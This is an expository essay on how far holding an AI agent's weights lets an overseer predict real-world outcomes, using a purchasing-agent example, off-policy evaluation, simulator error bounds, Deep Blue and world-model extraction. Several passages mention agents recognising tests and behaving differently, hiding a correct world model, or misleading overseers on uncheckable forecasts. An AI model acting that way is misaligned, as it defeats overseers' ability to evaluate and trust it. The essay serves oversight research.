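# Running an AI model versus predicting what it will cause: what access to the weights tells an overseer

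## What holding the weights lets an overseer do, and what an outcome depends on

The weights of an AI model are the numbers, usually billions of them, that are set by training and determine how the model responds to any input. Whoever holds them can run the model in private before anyone relies on it, and much safety testing consists of doing this. Such tests are a good way to find out what the model will write or do next. What happens afterwards also depends on computers, people and institutions outside the test. How far knowing the model's behavior helps to predict those later effects is partly a question of theory and partly one of experiment.

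A company might want to hand its purchasing to an AI agent, a language model that reads email, looks things up, and sends replies and orders by itself. Suppose a supplier writes that the price of a valve will rise from $40 to $46. Before letting the agent use a real account, the company can give it this email a thousand times and count the replies. If 700 propose $42 and 300 accept the increase, the company knows fairly well how its agent will reply. But the price it pays also depends on the supplier's sales manager, and the company cannot put the $42 proposal to her a thousand times.

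The *overseer* is whoever has to judge the system, here the company. The *policy* is the rule the system uses to choose its next action from what it has observed so far. For a language model, the policy is the weights plus the sampling settings. An *output* is a single response to a given input. The *environment* is everything that receives the system's actions and produces its next observations, including the mail server, the sales manager and her employer. A *trajectory* is the full alternating sequence of observations and actions in one run. The *outcome* is the resulting state of the world that the overseer cares about, such as valves in the warehouse at a given price. The *horizon* is the number of steps between the first action and that outcome.

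### Policy terms and environment terms

Let $o_1$ be the supplier's email, $a_1$ the agent's reply, $o_2$ whatever comes back, and so on up to step $T$. Let $h_t$ stand for everything the agent has seen and done up to and including $o_t$. The probability of a whole trajectory $\tau$, given the opening email, is then a product:

$$P(\tau \mid o_1) \;=\; \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(a_t \mid h_t)\; E(o_{t+1} \mid h_t, a_t)$$

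Each policy term $\pi$ is the chance that the agent takes this action after this history. Each environment term $E$ is the chance that the environment responds in this way. The policy terms can be computed from the weights, but the environment terms can't.

Engineers who study agents describe them the same way. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) represents a run as the opening prompt followed by alternating model and environment responses. In *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial on why agents vary from run to run, each observation depends on the agent's action and the current state of the environment, which includes databases, clocks, web pages and people. The agent sees only part of that state. So $E$ is probabilistic for the overseer even when each piece of software behind it is deterministic.

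In the valve example, suppose the company pays $42 only if the agent proposes that price and the supplier agrees. The probability that it pays $42 is 0.7 times $q$, where $q$ is the supplier's chance of agreeing. Somebody who knows the policy exactly but nothing about the supplier can only say that this probability is between 0 and 0.7. Running the agent another million times would give an estimate of the 0.7 to several decimal places but no information about $q$.

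The overseer's difficulty begins before the outcome, at the agent's second output, because the input for that output is the supplier's response to the first, which she doesn't have. She can use the weights to run the agent on an imagined refusal, counter-offer or silence, and find out accurately what it would do in each case. But there are too many possible replies to test them all. Hydari and Iqbal calculate that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (the word fragments a language model reads and writes) allows about $9.5 \times 10^{93}$ different sequences of only 20 tokens. They are counting what a model might write, but the same arithmetic applies to what it might receive. The overseer therefore has to choose which replies are worth trying, and that choice requires a guess about the environment.

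Small early differences can matter a good deal. In a toy example from the same tutorial, a customer-service agent has a 63.7% chance of starting by looking up the order and a 20.2% chance of starting by passing the case to a human. These two actions return different observations, so the runs have different histories from then on.

### What one can do to a program

An overseer who holds the weights can learn a great deal about single outputs. She can sample replies to the same input as many times as her budget allows, or read the probability of each next token directly from the model. She can change one detail of the input, such as the supplier's name, and see whether the agent becomes more generous. She can also inspect the numbers the model computes as it produces each token, which corresponding with the agent would not reveal. However, a model may recognise a test and behave differently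 in it.

Most of this strength comes from four things one can do to a program and can't do to the world.

- **Copy its state.** The overseer can save the agent just before it answers and start a thousand copies from that point. There is one sales manager, with one order book and one quarterly target.
- **Reset it.** If the agent sends something rude, the overseer reloads the earlier state and the insult is gone. The manager who has read it remembers.
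- **Hold everything else fixed.** The overseer can alter one word of the email and keep the weights, the context and the random seed (the number that starts the sampling sequence) the same, so any change in the reply comes from that word. Between two approaches to a real supplier the price of steel moves. Hydari and Iqbal make the point for software too: a seed cannot keep a web page unchanged or a database row fixed.
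- **Run it faster than real time.** The agent's side of a month of bargaining takes minutes of computing. If delivery takes six weeks, finding out whether the valves arrived takes six weeks.

Part of the environment is software, so the line between program and world isn't quite the line between policy and environment. For that part, Hydari and Iqbal recommend snapshots, recorded tool outputs and mock services, which restore some of the four operations, but an overseer can't take a snapshot of a person such as the sales manager.

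### Cost, and outputs that won't repeat

Even for predicting the model's own behavior, weight access has practical limits. The most obvious is the amount of computation needed. Bjarnason and colleagues had three open models attempt 500 software-repair tasks ten times each, at two sampling settings and in two scaffolds (the surrounding program that carries out a model's tool calls). The 60,000 runs used 25.58 billion tokens and 1.88 million tool calls, or about 31 tool calls per run. Ten attempts per task is also few for detecting rare actions. An action that an agent takes once in 10,000 runs has about a 90% chance of not appearing in a thousand.

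Results also varied between runs of the same model. One of the models, DeepSWE-preview, succeeded in 34.4% of attempts in one scaffold. Over five attempts, it solved 52.9% of the tasks at least once but only 15.5% every time. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on professional work in business software, describes this variation as a branching process. Repeated runs of one agent take different paths depending on which application it opens first or whether it retries a failed step, and the scores vary most on tasks that cross several applications.

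Turning off a language model's random sampling does not guarantee identical outputs. A setting called temperature controls how freely the model samples. At temperature 0 it always takes the most probable token, so in theory every run should be the same. For Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, Horace He gave one large open model the same request, to say something about Richard Feynman, 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 runs matched for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 went on to say that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and 8 that he was born in "New York City".

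The cause is rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum. *LLM-42* (2026) explains that a server processes many people's requests together in a batch, the batch size varies with demand, and the chip's order of addition changes with the batch size. When two candidate tokens are almost tied, a tiny difference in the sum can change which one is chosen.

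In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) measured how much hardware and batch size can change a model's output. They ran four small models on 12 combinations of chip type, chip count and batch size, always taking the most probable token. In the common 16-bit number format BF16, one reasoning model's accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics contest had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the 12 set-ups, and its answers differed in length by up to 9,000 tokens. Computing in 32 bits reduced both to zero on that test. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so 9 points is fewer than three of them. On a set of 500 problems, the same model's deviation was about 1 point.

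There is some disagreement about the mechanism. Yuan and colleagues blame the unpredictable order in which parallel threads run. Thinking Machines quotes that explanation and rejects it, because one chip repeating one multiplication a thousand times gives the same bits each time. It attributes the variation a user sees to how many other requests are processed alongside hers. If that's right, it helps overseers, because they can control the load on their own machines. With code that adds in the same order at every batch size, all 1,000 Feynman answers came out the same. A benchmark job that normally took 26 seconds took 42 with the better version of that code. *Vosti* (2026) adds that fixing the arithmetic alone isn't enough, because the scheduling and caching software determines which numbers reach the chip.

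Setting the temperature to 0 can also make an agent perform worse. In Bjarnason and colleagues' simpler scaffold, DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of tasks at its recommended temperature and 20.4% at temperature 0. An overseer who turns off sampling to make tests repeatable may therefore be testing a weaker agent than the one people will use.

An outcome can also depend on faults in how a model is served. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three bugs that degraded its Claude models in August and early September of that year. One bug sent requests to the wrong servers, affecting 0.8% of requests to one model at first and 16% in the worst hour. Another occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. Although Anthropic had the weights throughout, its evaluations did not detect the degradation, and a growing number of user complaints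 led it to investigate.

The gap can widen when other companies serve the model. In *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) studied hosts of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. They counted 23 providers for one DeepSeek model family and found that hosts of nominally the same model differed in how long an input they accept, which request formats they support and how they report errors. The researchers work for the platform that collected the data, and they did not compare the quality of the answers, so the study doesn't show how often users get worse ones. But if a host cuts off a long email thread, the model receives a different input from the one in the overseer's thousand test runs, which used the whole thread.

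"The policy" in the product above should therefore include the serving set-up as well as the weights and sampling settings. These faults are all on the policy side, and money and engineering can fix most of them, but there is no comparable fix for $q$.

### Deep Blue and Vingean uncertainty

Writers on AI alignment have long discussed what looks like the reverse situation, where someone can expect a particular outcome without being able to predict the moves that lead to it. Vinge's Principle, named after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, is the claim that a less intelligent agent can't predict the exact moves of a more intelligent one where perfect play is out of reach. The standard example is Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. *Vinge's Principle*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on alignment, argues that anyone who could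 foresee Deep Blue's moves could play at least as well by making those moves herself. Deep Blue's programmers couldn't play that well, so they couldn't foresee its moves, but they could still expect it to win.

That combination of growing doubt about the moves and growing confidence in the result is called Vingean uncertainty. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* distinguishes it from ordinary ignorance with an imaginary opponent, RandomBlue. Before each turn, you assign a probability to each move Deep Blue might make, and RandomBlue picks its move at random according to those probabilities. Your forecast of the next move is the same for both players, but you would expect to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue. Your forecast of the result therefore depends on more than your guesses about single moves. It also depends on your belief that Deep Blue chooses moves that help it win, which makes the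 result easier to predict than the moves themselves.

Arbital's statement of the principle covers only predictions made "without machine aid". A reader's comment under the entry asks whether a person could work through Deep Blue's calculations on paper, which is possible in principle. The team's own account, *Deep Blue* (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2001), gives an average speed of 126 million positions a second for the longer searches in the 1997 match. At that rate, a three-minute search covers about 23 billion positions. A person checking one position a second would need about 700 years to repeat that search, while a second Deep Blue would need three minutes.

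An overseer who holds the weights is like someone with a second Deep Blue. She is no longer in the Vingean position of being unable to predict a better player's exact moves, because she can run her copy in any position to find the machine's next move. The prediction is not perfectly reliable, since Campbell and colleagues report that Deep Blue's search was non-deterministic because timing affected which processor got which job. GreaterWrong's *Vingean reflection* notes that the programmers started the machine without knowing its exact moves or Kasparov's replies. A copy of Deep Blue lets the overseer find the machine's moves, but not Kasparov's replies, because she can't run him.

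Overseers generally use stand-ins when part of the environment is missing, and the IBM team used other grandmasters in place of Kasparov. Before the first match with him, in 1996, a smaller version of the machine played three grandmasters. It beat Ilya Gurevich 1.5–0.5, drew 1–1 with Patrick Wolff and lost 0–2 to Joel Benjamin. The full machine then lost to Kasparov 4–2. Before the rematch, the smaller version beat two other grandmasters, and the improved full machine then won 3.5–2.5. Confidence in the outcome depended on the machine's strength relative to Kasparov, which the team could only estimate from games against other people.

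### Why chess makes this look easier than it is

Apart from the opponent, a chess program's environment consists of the rules of chess. After a given move, the rules assign probability 1 to one new position and 0 to every other, so anyone can write down the environment term exactly and copy it to another computer. The opponent can also be a program, often the same one. All four operations then work on both sides of the product, and an overseer can play games to the end and count the results. LessWrong's *Logical game* calls this "logical" chess, in which one imagines that the universe has shrunk to the board and two players, with the rules as its laws of physics.

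A game between real players allows more options than logical noughts and crosses. Arbital's *Almost all real-world domains are rich* lists some of them: choosing a move to suit the opponent's psychology, bribing the referee, moving a piece while nobody is looking, and sabotaging the cameras. Alignment Forum's *Rich domain* calls a domain "rich" if its search space is too large and irregular for us to find all the best strategies and its known mechanics don't let us easily rule an event out. Logical noughts and crosses is at the poor end of this scale, and the real world is at the rich end. Vingean uncertainty disappears at the poor end because we already know the best play, so no machine can surprise us with a better one.

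The purchasing agent works in a more open-ended setting than a chess program does. The sales manager may agree to $42 or refuse. She may also forward the email to her director, check the company's credit, offer a different valve, go on holiday, or mention the exchange to a competitor of the company at a trade fair. In chess, an overseer who doesn't know how the opponent will play can at least list the legal replies and run the program on each, but the purchasing agent's overseer has no complete list of possible responses to start from.

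## What exact knowledge of the policy is worth over many steps, in theory

The purchasing agent's overseer can't list every reply a supplier might send, but she may have records of some. If an earlier version of the agent has been buying valves for a year, the company has thousands of real replies on file. Those suppliers were replying to the old agent, though, and she wants to know how the new one will do. Importance sampling, a standard statistical method, uses records of the old agent to estimate this without a model of the suppliers.

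### Reweighting old records

Suppose the old agent responded to the $46 email by proposing $42 half the time and accepting the increase the other half. In 1,000 recorded cases, it made 500 proposals and suppliers agreed to 200 of them, so the company paid $42 in 20% of cases. The new agent proposes $42 with probability 0.7. The overseer therefore counts each recorded proposal as 0.7/0.5 = 1.4 cases and each acceptance of the increase as 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. The 200 successful proposals count as 280, so she estimates that the company will pay $42 in 28% of cases with the new agent.

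With a single step she could have got there another way. Suppliers agreed to 40% of proposals, so $q$ is about 0.4, and 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28. Over a long exchange this stops working, because she would need a separate $q$ for every possible history. Reweighting still works. Write the probability of a whole trajectory under each agent as a product of policy terms and environment terms, and divide one by the other:

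$$w(\tau)=\frac{P_{\text{new}}(\tau)}{P_{\text{old}}(\tau)}=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_t\mid h_t)\,E(o_{t+1}\mid h_t,a_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t\mid h_t)\,E(o_{t+1}\mid h_t,a_t)}=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_t\mid h_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t\mid h_t)}$$

The environment terms cancel. To estimate how often the new agent will reach some outcome, the overseer adds up the weights $w(\tau)$ of the recorded runs that reached it and divides by the total number of runs. Jiang and Li (2015), in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, point out that this estimate is right on average and doesn't depend on the size of the environment. An overseer who knows both policies exactly can therefore make the estimate without knowing anything about the suppliers.

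Reweighting has two conditions. First, the overseer needs the probability that the old agent gave to each action it took, so the company must have either logged these numbers or kept the old weights. Recomputing them later is slightly risky, since the batch size can change the rounding. Second, the old agent must have had some chance of taking every action the new one might take in the same circumstances. Otherwise the ratio has a zero in the denominator. For example, if the old agent never threatened to change supplier, reweighting can't show how suppliers respond to threats. An old agent running at temperature 0 is the extreme case, because it took only one action after each history.

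The cancellation also assumes that $E$ is the same in the numerator and the denominator, so suppliers must behave now as they did when the company made the records. The records must also include whatever the old agent based its choices on. If a clerk took over the difficult accounts without recording it, the refusals in the file have a cause that the ratio leaves out.

### How the weights grow

Suppose an old policy chooses between two actions with probability 0.5 each, and a new one chooses the first with probability 0.6. Each recorded step then multiplies the weight by 1.2 or 0.8, equally often. The average multiplier is 1, but the average squared multiplier is 0.5 × 1.44 + 0.5 × 0.64 = 1.04, so the average squared weight after n steps is 1.04^n. Dividing the number of recorded runs by this average roughly estimates how many fresh runs of the new policy would be equally informative. A million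 recorded runs are worth about 675,000 fresh ones after 10 steps, 19,800 after 100 and 390 after 200.

At 200 steps, the most common kind of recorded run has 100 of each action. Its weight is 0.96 to the power of 100, or about 0.017, so it counts as about a sixtieth of a run. The new policy would typically take the first action about 120 times. Only about 3 in 1,000 recorded runs have at least that many, and each of those counts as 56 runs or more. The estimate is still right on average, but it depends on a few unusual runs.

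These two policies are very similar. If the new one instead took the first action with probability 0.9, the million runs would be worth about 7,100 runs of the new policy after 10 steps and about 50 after 20.

For a language model, the choice of step matters. An action is a whole message, and its probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If two versions differed at every token as much as in the first example, a single 200-token email would reduce a million records to 390. Real models often give the next token a probability close to 1, so the loss per token is usually smaller. The overseer can also treat all emails that propose $42 as one action, which removes most of the problem. But this assumes that suppliers respond the same way to every wording, and she can't test that by running the agent.

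Liu, Bacon and Brunskill (2019) prove in *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling* that, under fairly mild technical conditions, the variance of the plain estimate grows at least exponentially with the number of steps, at a rate that depends on how far apart the two policies are. *Low Variance Off-policy Evaluation with State-based Importance Sampling* (2022) draws the same conclusion for the average squared error.

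### Two ways to soften the cost

One remedy is to bring back a model of the environment and use the records only to correct it. Suppose the overseer guesses that suppliers agree to 35% of proposals, which gives 0.7 × 0.35 = 24.5% for the new agent. In the records, suppliers agreed 5 points more often than she guessed. Half the recorded cases were proposals, each with weight 1.4, so the correction is 0.5 × 1.4 × 5 = 3.5 points and the total is again 28%. Jiang and Li extend this "doubly robust" method from single decisions to sequences. The estimate is right on average even if the guess is bad, and a good guess leaves only small errors for the large weights to multiply. However, they show that the variance can stay large even with a perfect prediction of average results, if the environment is random enough.

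They also describe a variant that removes more of the variance by assuming that the model's transition probabilities are correct. This assumption introduces a bias that grows with the model's error and with the horizon.

The other remedy is to weight situations instead of whole histories. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2018), in *Breaking the Curse of Horizon*, compare how often each policy leads to a given state. If the new agent lets valve stocks run low twice as often as the old one, each low-stock moment in the records counts double, however the company got there. Liu, Bacon and Brunskill show that when these ratios are known and bounded, the variance of a total over $T$ steps grows no faster than $T^2$. Since the total can grow in proportion to $T$, the relative error need not grow. In practice someone has to estimate the ratios, and over short horizons the method can increase the variance.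 In one of Liu, Bacon and Brunskill's two-step examples, the variance is 0.23 with the plain method and 0.32 with the state-based one. *Doubly Robust Bias Reduction in Infinite Horizon Off-Policy Estimation* (2019) combines the two remedies, and its estimate is accurate if either the ratios or the predictions are.

State weights treat two runs that reach the same state as interchangeable, which is hard to justify for suppliers. The company's database may show "open order, $42 proposed" both for a sales manager the agent insulted in March and for one it didn't. A compromise is to multiply the ratios over recent steps only and assume that the effects of earlier steps have faded. *Off-Policy Evaluation in Partially Observed Markov Decision Processes under Sequential Ignorability* (2021) shows that this works when those effects fade quickly enough and the policies overlap enough. It also proves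 that, under those assumptions, no method can in general make the error shrink at a faster rate as data grows.

### When no method works

The agents discussed here choose each action based on the whole conversation so far. Zhang and Jiang (2025), in *Statistical Tractability of Off-policy Evaluation of History-dependent Policies in POMDPs*, prove that methods for evaluating such policies without a model of the environment face hard limits in several settings where part of the state is hidden. A method that fits a model avoids some of these limits.

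Jajoo (2026), in *Exponential Hardness of Off-Policy Evaluation under History-Dependent Logging*, takes up a case that earlier work left open and constructs an example in which nothing helps. An agent moves along two lanes that look identical. At each step it can continue in its lane or go through one of two gates, which lead to the upper and lower lanes. At the end it receives a reward with probability 1/4 in one lane and 3/4 in the other. The only unknown is which lane it enters if its first action is to continue. The new policy always continues, so its expected reward depends entirely on that unknown. The old policy mixed continuing with going through gates, and if a run includes even one gate, its reward gives no evidence about the unknown.

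With a horizon of 24 steps, only about one recorded run in 22,400 has no gate. Identifying the right answer 90% of the time takes 143,982 recorded runs, compared with 43 at a horizon of 4. The old policy visited both lanes often and gave every action a probability of at least 1/6, so the records would look quite comprehensive. The bound applies to every method, even for an overseer who has the full new policy, can query it without limit, and knows that the world is one of exactly two candidates.

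Seven fresh runs of the new policy would be enough at any horizon. Jajoo designed the example to be hard and doesn't claim that ordinary tasks resemble it. The paper is a preprint that acknowledges using ChatGPT to develop the arguments, though Lean, a program that checks proofs, has verified the main ones. A single counterexample rules out any general guarantee that weights plus a large, varied archive are enough, and this one suggests that a few real trials can be more useful than a very large archive.

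### Running the agent in an imperfect simulator

The overseer can build a simulator of the suppliers and run the new agent in it, instead of reweighting records. All the error then comes from the environment terms and none from the policy terms, because the agent in the simulator is the one she will release.

Let the simulator's error, $e$, be the largest total variation distance between its distribution over the next observation and the real one, across all histories and actions. Total variation distance is the biggest gap between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. If real suppliers agree 40% of the time and simulated ones 41%, and the only alternative is to refuse, the distance is 1%.

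Now imagine a real run and a simulated run side by side, with the same agent and the same random seed. *Exploration and Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator* (2026) restates a textbook fact that one needs here: it is possible to draw from two distributions jointly so that the draws differ with a probability equal to their total variation distance. So as long as the two runs have matched so far, they match for another step with probability at least $1-e$. They match for all $H$ steps with probability at least $(1-e)^H$, and in that case they have the same outcome. The probability of any outcome can therefore differ between simulator and reality by at most

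$$1-(1-e)^H$$

| Error per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.05% | 0.5% | 4.9% | 39% |

To guarantee an error of no more than 5 percentage points at 100 steps, the simulator has to be within about 0.05% at every step. Even if the overseer could see each mismatch as it happened, she would need about 6,000 matching steps in a row to be 95% confident that the mismatch rate was below 0.05%. Those steps would also have to be the kind the new agent will face.

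In reinforcement learning (the field that studies how agents learn from reward), this argument usually takes the form of the simulation lemma, which bounds the error in total reward when a discount factor $\gamma$ makes each later step count slightly less. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) shows that the original lemma overstates how errors compound, because it keeps adding the per-step error $e$ even after the sum exceeds 100% of the probability. The improved bound tracks how much the two distributions still overlap, which gives a factor of $(1-e)^t$ after $t$ steps. With a discount factor of 0.99, rewards between 0 and 1, and a per-step error of 1%, the largest possible total reward is 100. The original lemma allows an error of 99, which makes it almost useless, while the improved bound allows about 50.

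### Why the bound is a worst case

Lobel and Parr prove that their bound can't be improved, using a two-state example that is easy to restate in terms of valves. In the valve version, the real supplier never closes the company's account. The simulated supplier closes it with probability 1% a day and never reopens it, so the simulator's errors never cancel out. After 100 days, the simulator gives a 63% chance that the account is closed, when the true chance is 0%.

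If closed accounts reopened with probability 10% a day, the simulator would be just as wrong per step, but it would put the chance of a closed account at about 9% after 100 days. Many real systems have some tendency to recover like this, as when people chase up late deliveries or correct wrong invoices. Errors can also cancel out, or affect things that don't change the outcome.

The bound also uses the simulator's worst error anywhere, even in situations that the agent never gets into. A finer version of the lemma, which *Model-based RL as a Minimalist Approach to Horizon-Free and Second-Order Bounds* (2024) uses, adds up the errors at the states that the policy visits and counts each only as far as it changes the expected later reward. The weights help here because the overseer can run the agent in the simulator, see which situations come up most, and work on simulating those accurately.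 But those situations also depend on the simulator, so if it is wrong early on, she may work on the wrong ones.

If developers train the agent in the same simulator, training favors whatever earns reward there, including behavior that earns it only because the simulator is wrong. Lobel and Parr show that a policy that is optimal in the simulator can fall short of the best real policy by up to twice the error bound for a fixed policy. An average error measured under some other policy gives little assurance about a policy trained this way.

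In a conversation, the error has to be defined with care. A simulated supplier could agree and refuse in the right proportions but write in a recognisably different style. Compared word for word, its emails would then be at a total variation distance of nearly 1 from real ones, and the bound would be useless. The overseer can get a small $e$ only by sorting replies into kinds, such as agreement, refusal, or a counter-offer at a given price. This is legitimate if the agent reacts the same way to every email of one kind. She can test that with the weights by giving the agent the same refusal in a hundred wordings.

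### Extracting a model of the world from the agent

An agent that handles suppliers well has presumably learned something about suppliers, so it may be a source of information about more than its own actions. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a formal version of this idea. If an agent can achieve a wide enough range of goals, its policy determines the transition probabilities of its environment to within a stated error. The paper also gives a procedure for extracting those probabilities from the policy.

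To find $q$, the overseer gives the agent a series of unusual either-or goals. Suppose the agent has two buttons that only record its choice. The overseer tells it either to press the left button and then have at most 30 of its next 100 proposals succeed, or to press the right button and then have more than 30 succeed. A competent agent chooses the more likely result, so if $q$ is 0.4, it presses the right button. The overseer then repeats the question, raising the limit by one each time, and the agent switches to the left button at around 40. The switch marks the median number of successes, so $q$ is about 0.4. Nobody has to send any of the proposals, because only the choice of button matters.

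For an imperfect agent the switching point is blurred, and the theorem says by how much. Let $P$ be the true probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state, and $\hat P$ the extracted estimate. Let $n$ be the largest number of sub-goals, in sequence, that the agent can handle. Let $\delta$ be its failure rate, which means that it achieves every such goal with at least $1-\delta$ times the probability that the best possible agent would. Then

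$$|\hat P-P|\;\le\;\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

With $P$ at 0.5, a failure rate of 10% and 101 sub-goals, the error is guaranteed to be at most about 7.5 percentage points. That is accurate enough to tell a soft supplier from a hard one, but not for a simulator, since an error of 7.5% per step could grow to 54 points over 10 steps. The agent would have to handle sequences of about two million sub-goals to guarantee the 0.05% error per step that the 100-step forecast above needed.

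The error bound is larger relative to the probability when events are rare. For a transition with a true probability of 0.1%, the same agent guarantees only that the error is at most about 0.5 percentage points, nearly five times the probability itself. Richens and colleagues conclude that an imperfect agent need not have learned such transitions at all, so an overseer can't count on learning about an unlikely disaster from the agent's policy. They also prove that an agent that is optimal only for the immediate next result need not contain any model of the environment, so being good at single replies doesn't guarantee that an agent has one.

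The method was tested on a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. As the agent learned to handle longer goals, the average error of the extracted model fell roughly as the theorem predicts. This held even though the agent failed completely on some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. The result is encouraging, but a 20-state environment is far simpler than a market.

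### What the theorem assumes

The environment has to be finite and fully visible to the agent, its probabilities must not change over time, and every state must be reachable from every other. These conditions rule out environments where something irreversible can happen, such as a supplier's bankruptcy, or where something relevant is hidden from the agent, such as the sales manager's private opinion of the company.

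Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removes some of these restrictions. The result still holds if the agent acts partly at random, provided its failure rate is below one half, and if it can't see the full state. For agents that don't act at random, a much smaller set of goals is also enough. But the extension to hidden states is limited, because the goals still refer to the true state, so an agent can achieve one without being able to tell that it has. If the goals refer only to what the agent observes, the argument fails. In a world where every state looks the same, for example, the best policy doesn't depend on the transition probabilities, so they can't be recovered from it. Cifuentes adds that the result might also fail if agents had to achieve their goals quickly.

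The assumption that matters most to an overseer is the failure rate. It measures how well the agent does in the real environment compared with the best possible agent, so she can't read it from the weights. If she already knew it for long sequences of goals, she would know much of what she wanted to find out. The theorem is therefore more useful after an agent has shown broad competence in the world than before its release. Richens and colleagues also point out that in environments nobody can learn well enough to plan in, no agent can be sure of a low failure rate over long horizons. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee a model of the environments that are hardest to predict.

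### Wrong predictions and hidden ones

Suppose the agent learned about suppliers during a steel glut, when they agreed to 40% of proposals. They now agree to 10%, but the button procedure would still give 40%. Richens and colleagues cover this case with a variation of their theorem. If the agent only acts consistently with its own model of the world, the same procedure recovers that model, whether or not it is true. The overseer gets a forecast from a source that may be well informed, and she has to check it against reality like any other forecast.

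The agent might also have a correct model and not reveal it. If it recognises the button questions as a test, nothing in its training guarantees that it will choose as it would in real bargaining. Such an agent fails at those goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption, but its choices look the same as those of an agent that is mistaken. Asking it in plain English whether the valves will arrive has the same weakness.

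In 2021, Paul Christiano and colleagues gave the name "eliciting latent knowledge" to the problem of getting a model to report what it has learned about the world when the person asking can't check the answer. Richens and colleagues cite that work when discussing how hard it is to audit an agent that knows more about its environment than its supervisor does.

An overseer with the weights can also train a second program, a reporter, to read the agent's internal numbers and answer questions about what will happen. She trains it on past cases where she knows the answer, such as whether an order arrived. Two different reporters would do equally well on those cases: one that translates what the agent's internal numbers imply about the valves, and one that works out what she would believe after looking at the delivery records. They agree whenever the records are right, but disagree when, for example,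 the supplier has marked an order as delivered and sent nothing, and the agent's internal numbers reflect this. If the overseer was fooled in some of the training cases, she will have labelled them wrongly, and training will favour the second reporter.

Richens and colleagues see advantages in both methods. Reading internal numbers may recover knowledge that an agent has but uses badly, which the button procedure can miss. But because people supply the labels, it can be unclear whether the knowledge was in the agent or came from the reporter's training. The button procedure avoids this ambiguity, and it doesn't require the weights because it queries the agent from outside.

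The overseer can test the agent's short-term predictions by recording them, waiting, and seeing how many come true. If it says that 40% of suppliers will agree and 40% do, she has some reason to trust it about next week's suppliers. A good record on these forecasts is much weaker evidence about a rare event or a result two years away, and an agent that wanted to mislead her about one of those could still be accurate about everything she can check.

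## Which outcomes can be forecast without a copy of the world

An overseer can still predict some outcomes even if she has no good simulator, no useful old records and no forecast from the agent that she can trust. In 1997, for example, anyone could have predicted that Deep Blue would beat an amateur, without a copy of the amateur to test it on. Other outcomes stay uncertain even for someone who knows exactly how the environment works.

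### Agents that steer towards a result

Suppose the purchasing agent has ten suppliers and tries the next one whenever a supplier refuses $42. If each agrees independently with probability $q=0.4$, the chance that at least one agrees is $1-0.6^{10}$, or 99.4%. If the overseer has overestimated $q$ and the true figure is 0.2, the chance is still 89%. With a single supplier, the same mistake would mean forecasting 40% for something that happens 20% of the time.

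The agent tries again after a refusal, so the result depends less on the environment terms, but how the agent reaches it remains uncertain. With $q$ at 0.4, the first supplier makes the sale 40% of the time, the second 24% and the third 14%.

Steering also explains why you would expect to beat RandomBlue, the player that draws its moves from your own forecasts of Deep Blue's, even if those forecasts are well calibrated. Good calibration means that moves you give a 5% chance are played 5% of the time. Arbital notes that giving each of 20 legal moves a 5% chance guarantees this.

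You will probably assign small probabilities to many odd-looking moves. Deep Blue plays one of these only if its search has found that the move is strong, while RandomBlue plays them regardless of strength. If 2% of RandomBlue's moves are serious blunders, it makes at least one in 55% of 40-move games. An unlikely move should therefore make you more pessimistic about the game if Deep Blue plays it, because its search has probably found something you missed, and more optimistic if RandomBlue does.

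Being unpredictable doesn't make a player skilled. Under *expected creative surprises*, an older LessWrong version of the argument with Kasparov in place of Deep Blue, one reader commented that a player who picks moves at random is also unpredictable, yet you'd be confident of beating him. Another commented that a player who draws moves at random from someone's forecasts is only as strong as the forecaster. Someone who had solved chess would supply perfect forecasts. An overseer with a second Deep Blue is close to that position, because a RandomBlue built from her forecasts would be Deep Blue.

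### What the steering argument needs

The argument assumes that the overseer knows what the agent is trying to achieve and that the agent is good at achieving it in this environment. IBM had reason to believe both about Deep Blue, which it had built to win at chess and had watched play strong opponents. Both assumptions are open to doubt for the purchasing agent.

Arbital suggests that if the outcomes of an agent's past actions have a compact description, one might infer that it describes the agent's goal and expect more of the same. But several descriptions usually fit. An agent that has bought $42 valves for a year could want low total costs or a low invoice price. These goals lead to different choices when a supplier offers $38 valves that will fail within a year. If the agent cares only about the invoice price, greater competence makes things worse, because it makes the agent more likely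 to find the bad valves.

The overseer is often testing what the agent's goal is, so she can't assume she knows it. With the weights, she can put the $38 offer to the agent a thousand times and see how often it accepts. But she has to think of that offer first, and the agent may recognise the test.

Competence is also specific to an environment, and other people in that environment may be pursuing their own goals. The sales manager wants a high price about as much as the agent wants a low one, and the result depends on which of them bargains better. The 99.4% figure is also correct only if the suppliers' answers are independent, and they may not be. If all ten suppliers follow the same steel price and always give the same answer, trying ten is no better than trying one, and the chance is back to 40%.

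Even when both premises hold, the agent secures only the result it aims at. Knowing that the valves will be cheap does little to help an overseer predict whether a small supplier will lose its main customer.

### Averages over many cases

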